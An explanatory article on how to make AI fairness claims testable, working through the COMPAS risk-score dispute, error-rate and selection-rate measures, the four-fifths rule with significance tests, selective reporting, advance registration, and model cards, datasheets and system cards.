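# Making AI fairness claims checkable: documentation, benchmarks and reproducible tests

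## What a fairness claim is and what it means to check one

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software to score how likely people are to repay a loan, do well in a job, need extra care or commit another crime. Much of this software takes its scoring rule from past records, so if past decisions put a group at a disadvantage, the scores can repeat that disadvantage. Developers and the organisations that buy from them therefore often claim that a system treats groups fairly.

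A testable fairness claim is a statement that a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people by no more than a stated amount. The groups are usually protected groups, which are defined by a trait such as race, sex, age or religion on which the law restricts discrimination. An example is "False positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by at most five percentage points", which test results could contradict. No result could contradict "The system is free of bias", because it doesn't specify a quantity to measure.

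Who does the testing also matters. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 tools that US courts and prisons use to predict re-offending. For most of them, only one or two US studies had checked whether the predictions were accurate, and the tool's own developers had often run those studies. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported this finding in its 2016 method article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and ran its own test. It acted as a third party, meaning a person or body that neither built nor uses the system and can report findings without the developer's approval.

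### The measures, worked on one case

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant. It turns a questionnaire and official records into a score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of re-offending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained them through a public-records request, matched them to later arrests, and published its data and code. It treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and followed defendants for two years. Its published counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants are enough to calculate every common group measure.

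| Measure | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | new arrest ÷ everyone | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Selection rate | rated low risk ÷ everyone | 1,522 / 3,696 = 41.2% | 1,600 / 2,454 = 65.2% |
| False positive rate | rated higher risk, no new arrest ÷ all with no new arrest | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | rated low risk, new arrest ÷ all with a new arrest | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
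| Positive predictive value | rated higher risk, new arrest ÷ all rated higher risk | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here a low-risk label. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, here 65.2% − 41.2%, or 24 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 41.2 / 65.2, or 0.63. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the ratio needs to be accompanied by a statistical test. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

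Unlike selection rates, error rates measure how often decisions were wrong, so calculating them requires a record of what happened afterwards. A false positive is a person whom the tool rated higher risk but who had no new arrest, and a false negative is a person whom it rated low risk but who did have one. A system has error rate balance if its false positive and false negative rates are each equal across groups. It has predictive parity if its positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who had a new arrest, is equal across groups.

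An error rate depends on its denominator, which is easy to get wrong. In a later reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, against 23 per cent of comparably scored white defendants. Those figures are false positive rates, whose denominator is all defendants in each group with no new arrest. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants were misclassified, which reverses the order of the two groups.

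### Two sides, each right on its own measure

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants was still three times that for white defendants. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, sex and later re-offending, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

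Northpointe re-analysed the data and defended the tool on predictive parity. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, similar shares of each group were arrested again, 63 and 59 per cent by ProPublica's count. Northpointe was testing a different claim from ProPublica's, so it did not need to dispute ProPublica's arithmetic. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quoted in its reply, thought the score might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both parties were right.

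No adjustment to the score could have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down the equation that ties the measures together, with p for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool had a positive predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups. If the groups' base rates were 51 and 39 per cent, their false positive rates would have to be 45 and 28 per cent. Equalising the false positive rates would make the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

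Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They required that a score mean the same thing in each group, and that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score regardless of group. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Both can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies whether people or software assign the scores.

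Fairness can still be measured, but a claim has to name its measure, and choosing the measure is a decision about values. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that the COMPAS dispute was not really about mathematics. Predictive parity keeps the meaning of a score the same across groups, while error rate balance concerns who bears the mistakes, and expressing the choice between them in formulas hides it from the people it affects most. Chouldechova similarly judges that equal selection rates suit hiring or admissions but are hard to justify as a standard for predicting re-offending.

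### Reproduction, replication and audit

Checking a result can mean several things. Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data, code and settings. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or a new method. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, ending in a report.

Fields define reproduction and replication differently, sometimes in opposite ways. The definition of reproduction above comes from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a US report that reserves replication for studies that gather their own data. The definition of replication above also allows a new method, which brings it closer to the usage of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. The ACM used to define the two words the other way round, until *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced a swap.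 A "replicated" badge on a computing paper from 2019 therefore means roughly what "reproduced" means on one from 2021.

Machine-learning researchers use these terms even more loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) found eight distinct topics grouped under "reproducibility". *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) divides replication into two types, depending on whether the new team rebuilds the same experiment or designs a new one. Readers who see these terms in a vendor's report should check what the testers kept the same.

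COMPAS has been the subject of both a reproduction and a replication. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) recomputed ProPublica's tables from the published files and got the same counts, which is a reproduction, though Barenstein calls it replicating. ProPublica's analysis provides a replication, because it used new data from Broward County to test how well the score ranks people. Northpointe's 2009 study had reported a concordance of 68 per cent, meaning that in pairs where only one person re-offended, that person had the higher score 68 per cent of the time. ProPublica got 63.6 per cent. A reproduction should match the original almost to the last digit, but a replication seldom does, and the National Academies advise reporting how closely two results agree instead of a pass or a fail.

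ProPublica's project as a whole was closer to an audit, and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the COMPAS data as the product of an audit. The journalists started with the scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and linked them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the links were wrong. The journalists never had the scoring formula, but they did not need it to compare error rates.

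The COMPAS data do not clearly show who was jailed before trial and who was released, so they cannot be used to check the decisions themselves. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that judges often override risk scores and that each jurisdiction sets its own thresholds. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores on another tool, although that tool's guidelines say never to use it that way. A score with equal error rates can still contribute to unequal decisions, and people would discover this only by examining the system in use.

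### An error in the published file

Because ProPublica had published its data, other people could find its mistakes. Barenstein, an economist, plotted the number of defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening, which researchers who used the file before him had apparently not done.

ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could observe people for two full years only if they were screened by 1 April 2014. It dropped people screened after that date if they had no new arrest, but kept those who were arrested again within two years. The file therefore included 998 people screened after the cutoff, all of them recidivists. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

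Correcting the error does not change false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest. It barely changes false negative rates, because the 998 had much the same spread of scores as the other recidivists. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. But positive predictive values fall from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for white defendants. In Barenstein's corrected counts, the gap between the groups is 6.0 percentage points, up from 3.8. ProPublica's error had therefore helped Northpointe's side of the argument by making the gap look smaller. A claim that predictive values differ by no more than five points would pass on the published file and fail on the corrected one.

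Northpointe had worked from the same file and missed the error. Three criminal justice specialists who wrote a separate rejoinder to ProPublica also missed it, and it seems that many of the computer scientists who adopted the data as a standard test set did too. Re-running the code would not have helped them, because a faithful reproduction returns 45.1 per cent every time. Someone had to look at the individual records to find the error, which a summary table would not have allowed. Researchers still disagree about the statistics. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists two main criticisms of work on bias in COMPAS, the first of which concerns the base rate that researchers use.

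### Whether the number measures the harm

A reproducible and replicated result may still not be valid, because validity depends on whether the number measures the harm at issue. Nobody observes re-offending directly, so COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, and ProPublica used the same definition. Jacobs and Wallach object that arrests include people who did nothing and omit crimes that never led to an arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate rises, some predictions count as correct only because of how the group is policed, and every figure in the table above except the selection rate changes. Bao and colleagues add that this bias is likely to differ between the racial groups that a fairness test compares.

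Two risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement is false reassurance. Their example from medicine shows how much harm a poor proxy can do. Some US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that patients with greater needs cost more. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

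Whether a stand-in for the intended outcome is good enough can be partly tested. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives a procedure for testing whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not measure. For COMPAS, this means comparing how well recidivism models predict re-arrest with how well they predict race or being under 25. Even with this test, the authors accept re-arrest as a target only with heavy qualification. A tester can show that a stand-in fails, but can only argue that it is good enough.

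### From a claim to an outside result

An independent check of a fairness claim requires several things, each of which depends on the ones before it. The claim must name the groups, the measure and the tolerance. Documents, such as the short structured reports called model cards, must record which system and data the claim covers. The developer and the outside tester must use the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The code and settings must be specified well enough for two teams to get the same result. The outside tester must be able to run the test on the deployed system. Finally, the outside result must be published whether or not the developer likes it.

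ProPublica had to improvise much of this. It based its definition of recidivism on a vendor study and a practitioners' guide, and chose its own cutoff. It could obtain the scores through a records request because a sheriff's office held them in a state with strong open-records laws. Such a request can't be used to get the files of a private employer that screens job applicants.

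## Writing a fairness claim that an outsider can test

Stating a fairness claim precisely before anyone tests it leaves much less room for a dispute like the one over COMPAS, but few developers seem to do this.

### What hiring vendors have claimed

The best evidence on how developers word their claims comes from hiring. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues narrowed 322 recruitment companies to 18 vendors of algorithmic tests for screening applicants. In April 2019 they searched those vendors' websites, including white papers and webinars. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own tests, and only three of those named the four-fifths rule. The researchers recorded no information about validation (evidence that a test measures something relevant to the job) for 13 of the 18.

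One vendor wrote that its test "does not show bias against women or minority respondents". That claim doesn't specify a measure of bias, a tolerance or which minorities it covers. Another vendor called its AI unbiased because of its "full spectrum database". Such a database may make a fair result more likely, but it doesn't show that the result is fair.

Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that the vendors may have done more than they published. The vendors' websites may also have changed since the survey. But no later survey seems to have replaced it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, still relies on it for evidence about vendors' claims.

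### The parts of a testable claim

A vendor of a screening test could instead write something like this:

> Each racial group's pass rate was at least 0.80 times that of the group with the highest rate, among everyone who completed version 4.2 of the test for a US warehouse job between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The pass mark was 60. This holds for each employer's job separately, and for women and men within each racial group. We count the claim as met only where the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio lies above 0.80.

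If the vendor left out any part of this claim, it could answer a bad result by saying that it had meant something else.

**System version and decision.** Eight of the 18 vendors built their tests from data on each client's own employees, so "our tool" meant a different model for each customer. The same scores also produce different selection rates at different cutoffs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers using a single vendor's tests sort applicants into two, three or five bands. Anyone making a claim about selection rates has to state which bands count as selected.

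**Population and period.** *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a city that hires firefighters to serve Brooklyn. An analyst checking whether the hiring disadvantages women could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or with that of all New York City, and the two comparisons may give different results. Some US plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. For a screening test, the obvious population is the people who applied, but the vendors who described their bias checks in 2019 ran them before real applicants had used the model.

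**Groups and intersections.** Suppose 100 people in each of four groups take a test, and 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 30 white men pass. The pass rate is 40 per cent for Black and white applicants, and for women and men. But Black women pass at 0.6 times the rate of Black men. A claim that the test is fair could therefore be true for race and sex separately but false for their combinations. The claim should say whether it covers combinations, and how it treats applicants who did not report their race.

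A fairness claim also needs to specify the comparison group. The four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Watkins and colleagues found that computer scientists had used the majority group instead, and that popular fairness software had adopted the change. The two versions produce different results whenever the majority group does not have the highest selection rate.

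An analyst choosing a fairness metric has to decide whether to compare selection rates or error rates. They also have to decide which outcome to count, because this changes the ratio between groups. If 96 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, but the second group fails two and a half times as often as the first.

**Unit of analysis.** A vendor can pool results from every job that uses its tests or examine each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did both for one vendor. In the pooled data, 52.5 per cent of Black and 58.3 per cent of white applicants got a recommendation, a ratio of 0.90. Of the positions with enough data to examine separately, 17.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They argue that US guidelines call for the separate analysis because the guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a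 single employer. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) examines individual applicants, testing whether a decision changes when the software replaces information linked to a protected trait.

The threshold and the treatment of uncertainty remain, and US employment practice has a standard answer for both.

### The two-part US test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) is looser than most summaries. Agencies "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher ratio that way. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

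Analysts often make this into a test with two conditions. In the version that Bommasani and colleagues use, a group suffers adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and a statistic called z is at least 1.96:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The z statistic is the gap between the two rates divided by the gap that chance typically produces. If the true rates were equal, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

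Suppose a test selects 50 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of another. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84. With 200 applicants in each group, the overall selection rate p is 0.46 and the denominator of z is 0.050, so z is 0.08 / 0.050, or 1.6. With 5,000 in each group, the denominator falls to 0.010 and z rises to 8.0.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. To get its two ends, divide and multiply the observed ratio by this factor, where e is the base of natural logarithms:

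e^(1.96 × √[(1 − s₁)/(s₁n₁) + (1 − s₂)/(s₂n₂)])

The factor is 1.24 with 200 applicants per group and 1.044 with 5,000.

| | 200 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| z | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.68 to 1.04 | 0.805 to 0.877 |
| Adverse impact on the two-part test? | No | No |
| Statistically significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Ratio shown to be above 0.8? | No | Yes, narrowly |

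### "No significant difference" is a weaker claim than "above 0.8"

With 200 applicants per group, the vendor could truthfully write "We found no statistically significant difference between groups." The same data are compatible with a true ratio of 0.68, well below the threshold, though most readers would take the sentence as good news. The vendor with 5,000 applicants per group could not write it, because its difference is statistically significant (z = 8.0), yet that vendor has far better evidence that the ratio is above 0.8.

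Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain the asymmetry by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Such a test starts from an assumption, which strong enough evidence can reject but no evidence can confirm. The starting assumption therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor assumes that a tool complies, the auditor has to find evidence against that assumption, so the developer does best by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor assumes that the tool does not comply, the developer has to supply enough data to reject that assumption.

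A developer that claims a ratio above 0.8 should accept the second arrangement, which in practice means the whole interval must lie above 0.8. This takes more data than many employers have. Even if both groups passed at 50 per cent, each would need about 155 applicants. With observed rates of 50 and 42 per cent, each would need about 3,840. A small employer may have to write "We do not have enough applicants to tell", which is also useful to an outsider. pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, has used the label "No Evidence of Bias" for ratios from 0.9 upwards, but a ratio means little without the number of applicants.

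### Objections to a fixed threshold

A cutoff of 0.8 suggests more precision than the data usually support. A ratio of 0.79 fails and one of 0.81 passes, although most samples cannot distinguish the two. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical critique, showed that the rule can often produce large errors in both directions. If two groups of 50 have the same true selection rate of 50 per cent, chance alone will put the observed ratio below 0.8 about one time in four. If the true rates are 50 and 37.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.75, and each group has 200 applicants, the observed ratio will be above 0.8 nearly three times in ten. Adding the z condition removes most of the false alarms in the first case but catches none of the missed gaps in the second.

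Legal scholars make a different complaint. Raghavan and Kim point out in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* that the rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to use it to decide whether a plaintiff has an initial case. Watkins and colleagues add that courts give more weight to significance tests. A vendor that advertises a passing ratio as proof of legal compliance is therefore claiming too much. It may also have given no evidence that its test works, since an employer that picked applicants by lottery would tend to pass too.

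These are good reasons not to treat 0.8 as the boundary of discrimination, but a claim still needs a threshold, because no result can prove it wrong unless the developer says how large a gap would. Developers can better address false precision by publishing the interval, the raw counts and the gap in percentage points beside the ratio. They should also explain why the chosen tolerance suits the decision, since a gap that is acceptable when choosing whom to interview may be too large when choosing whom to jail.

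The rule's legal basis has also weakened. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they threaten employers with liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so push them to make decisions based on race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has proposed rescinding them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, but the National Law Review reported that none had yet appeared and that other agencies could keep using the Guidelines.

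The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can still face liability for unintended disparities because the opinion lacks the force of law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) similarly reported that employers are not free to stop monitoring their selection tools. Anyone drafting a claim should therefore write out the ratio, the formula and the threshold in full. If the government withdrew the four-fifths rule, "at least 0.80 times the highest group's rate" would keep its meaning, while "complies with the four-fifths rule" would be hard to interpret.

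### Selective reporting and advance registration

A developer can follow every rule above and still mislead by waiting until it has seen the results to choose the metric, groups, period or threshold that makes the outcome look best. This selective reporting does not require false data. For example, on ProPublica's published counts, COMPAS meets a tolerance of five percentage points for positive predictive value but fails it for false positive rates.

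Choosing which period to report can be just as effective. If the vendor of the tool with a true ratio of 0.75 measures it afresh in each of five quarters, with 200 applicants per group each time, the measured ratio has about an 82 per cent chance of exceeding 0.8 in at least one quarter. A vendor that published only its best quarter would therefore usually have a passing figure.

Some vendors may produce a milder version of this without intending to. Raghavan and colleagues describe several that build a model, test it for adverse impact, modify it if it fails, and test it again. If they use the same data each time, they may fit the model to that sample's quirks, and the final test will then overstate how well the tool performs on new applicants. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

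Testing many groups or jobs creates the opposite problem, false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one, even if every true gap is zero. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. After such a correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants in Bommasani and colleagues' study fell from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent. The researchers use the corrected figure for their main results but say that the uncorrected one may matter equally to an enforcement agency. A vendor would prefer the lower figure, so the claim should specify in advance which correction applies.

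To an outsider, selective reporting usually looks like something missing or out of place. The metric may change from one annual report to the next, or the cutoff may be one that no customer uses. A report may give results for women and for Black applicants but not for Black women, or cover seven months without explaining why. These signs don't prove bad faith, but each is a reason to ask for the complete results, including the number of comparisons the developer ran. ProPublica eased doubts about its choice of cutoff by reporting its COMPAS results at a second cutoff as well as its main one.

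With advance registration, before seeing any results, the tester writes down the full claim and the analysis plan and deposits a dated copy with someone who cannot quietly alter it, such as a public registry. The tester also commits to publishing the results, whatever the outcome. Readers can then compare the report with the plan and see what changed. Leading medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2005, for much the same reason.

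Registration does not stop a developer that already holds the data from running the test privately and then registering only a plan it knows will succeed. The developer can rule this out by registering a test on future applicants, such as everyone assessed in the next six months. Alternatively, a third party can hold the test data and run the analysis.

Analysts who register a plan should still be free to look beyond it. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's file by plotting screening dates, which few analysts would have thought to put in a plan. A report can include such discoveries if it labels them as unplanned, so that readers know to test them again on new data.

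## Model cards, datasheets and system cards: what developers must write down

An outsider who wants to test a fairness claim needs to know which model it covers, which people the developer tested the model on and how the developer calculated the result. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several standard documents for recording these facts. The best known is the model card, a short structured report on what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Most developers who publish one do so voluntarily, although the EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems.

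### The model card, field by field

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a one- or two-page document with nine fields, so that buyers and the public could learn about a model's failures before its release. Until then, people had often discovered these failures by experiencing them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and her later research showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

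The proposal includes an example card for software that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling. The table shows what the card contains and how an auditor could use each field.

| Field | Entry on the smile detector's card | What an auditor can do with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, from researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network for images | Confirm that the model under test is the one on the card, and see who has an interest in the result |
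| Intended use | Cartoon effects, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion | Choose realistic test cases, and spot customers who use the model for something else |
| Factors | Tested by gender and age group; race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity may also matter | See which groups and conditions the developer thought relevant but did not test |
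| Metrics | Four error rates at a cutoff of 0.5, with 95 per cent confidence intervals | Calculate the same figures, and try other cutoffs |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos | Reproduce the results, and judge whether the data resemble real use |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA | Look for groups with few examples, and for overlap with the test data |
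| Quantitative analyses | Each error rate by gender, by age group and by the two combined | Compare the gaps between groups with the developer's claim |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them | Learn which harms the developer considered and what it did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories | Decide what to test first |

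The four error rates are the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false discovery rate (the share of reported smiles that were wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of reported non-smiles that were wrong). On the card, all four are between 0.04 and 0.14 at the chosen cutoff.

The breakdown by group showed two problems. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups, so the detector was more often wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience. They thought it would be most useful where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence, as in an app that picks out fun moments from an album.

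Before attributing the first problem to the model, an auditor would want to know how many people in each group were really smiling. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10 per cent of unsmiling faces, in every group. If half of one group are smiling, 10 per cent of the detector's reported smiles are wrong. If only 30 per cent of another group are smiling, the figure rises to 21 per cent, although the detector works equally well on both. The template includes error bars but not these counts. An auditor can count the smiles in the smile detector's test data because CelebA is public, but would have to request the counts for a model tested on private data.

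According to the card, the group labels came from annotators who judged each celebrity's gender and age from the photo, so the results for older men cover people who looked like older men to an annotator. Self-reported labels might produce different gaps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for traits such as race and gender, or at least a clear statement that the labels record someone else's perception.

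The template also asks for results on combinations of groups. To explain why, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women accused General Motors of refusing to hire them. The court rejected the claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories.

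None of the nine fields in a model card is for the largest gap the developer considers acceptable, so a developer that wants to use the card to support a fairness claim has to add it.

The proposal's second example covers a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity. The card describes a test that doesn't need the tool's training data, which Jigsaw kept private. The testers inserted identity terms into template sentences and measured how well the tool separated toxic from harmless sentences for each term. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly. An auditor may therefore learn little about one version from the previous version's fairness results, and the developer needs to update the card with each release. According to the card, the template sentences cover only a small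 set of very specific comments, so even performance on them doesn't guarantee the same on real comments.

### What datasheets, FactSheets and system cards add

A model card usually describes the data only briefly. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a separate document for the data, the datasheet, named after the technical sheets that accompany electronic components. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, summarises a datasheet's contents as the dataset's motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. Mitchell and colleagues also leave it to the data's documentation to record who labelled the examples, what instructions and pay they received, and how often the labellers agreed with each other.

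These details matter for fairness because a model can reproduce a flaw in its data while scoring well on a test that has the same flaw. A careful datasheet for ProPublica's COMPAS file, for example, would have given the rule for including defendants, which might have exposed the error that Barenstein later found. But a datasheet doesn't show how any one model performs, and developers may train many models on the same dataset.

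IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet for customers of AI services, basing it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a supplier states that its product meets certain requirements. A FactSheet covers a service's safety and security as well as its accuracy. It also makes clear that the supplier is answerable for the whole service, which may combine several models. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method for writing FactSheets, in which the people at each stage of development answer questions about that stage. This could help an auditor, because the person who chose the training data may have left by the time someone asks about it.

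A system card covers a whole product, including its filters and instructions as well as its models. Meta, which introduced the format in 2022, pointed out that the same kind of image model might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. A system card can describe each step from the input to the final ranking or decision. For a hiring tool, it could record the pass mark and what the recruiter sees, neither of which is part of the model. For a chatbot, it could describe the filters that decide which requests to refuse. *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) cites research showing that refusal rates can differ by gender, nationality and religion even if the underlying model stays the same.

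Developers don't always publish the document that an auditor needs. When NTIA wrote its report, Google had published a model card for PaLM 2, the language model behind its Bard chatbot, but no equivalent for Bard, so an auditor testing Bard would have had a description of only one component. Even a full set of documents may leave out details of the fairness test, such as the exact prompts, so Vladimirova and colleagues propose adding a Fairness Card.

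### One fairness entry, written two ways

Vague entries often start as vague requirements inside the development team. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of a rule for a loan system: "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Developers could not tell what to measure. Read literally, the rule might even stop the lender from considering an applicant's income.

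Imagine a model that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. A developer working from such a rule might write this on its model card:

> We tested the model extensively for bias using industry best practice. It treats all applicants fairly, regardless of background.

Like the hiring vendors' vaguer claims, this entry gives an auditor nothing to check. The developer could instead have written:

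> This entry covers version 3.1 with a cutoff of 20 per cent, above which the lender refuses the loan. We tested it on 10,000 personal loans that one UK lender made between January and June 2024, before it used the model, and followed each loan for 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, the share the model would have refused differs by no more than five percentage points between any two groups below. Borrowers stated their own sex and age.
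>
> | Group | Repaid | Model would have refused | False positive rate | 95% interval |
> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Women under 35 | 1,600 | 192 | 12.0% | 10.4–13.6% |
> | Women 35 and over | 2,400 | 240 | 10.0% | 8.8–11.2% |
> | Men under 35 | 2,000 | 220 | 11.0% | 9.6–12.4% |
> | Men 35 and over | 3,000 | 270 | 9.0% | 8.0–10.0% |
>
> The largest gap is 3.0 points (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 4.9). We did not test by race, because the lender does not record it. We cannot calculate error rates for people the lender turned down in 2024, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Auditors can request the scores, outcomes and code.

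With this entry, an auditor could run version 3.1 on the same loans and compare the counts. The auditor could also test the claim on another lender's loans or at a cutoff of 15 per cent. If the developer had reported results only by sex, the card would have shown a gap of one point instead of three.

A critic who read the second entry would know what the developer had and had not tested. The entry doesn't prove that the model is fair, and the critic could still argue that five points is too generous, that refusals matter more than errors, or that a lender should find a way to test by race.

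### How developers fill in the documents

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, as it stood on 1 October 2022. Of its 74,970 model repositories, 32,111 (42.8 per cent) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that indicated particular sections. The table gives the share of cards that contained each section.

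| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Results by group would normally appear in the evaluation section, which about five in six cards lacked. Only 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections that did exist discussed performance results, so roughly 4 per cent of all cards had results there. Liang and colleagues add that these results tended to cover the whole test set, which can hide errors that affect particular groups. A keyword search will have missed some results under unusual headings, and many of the models were probably experiments that nobody meant to use for serious decisions. Still, more than half of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models had no evaluation section.

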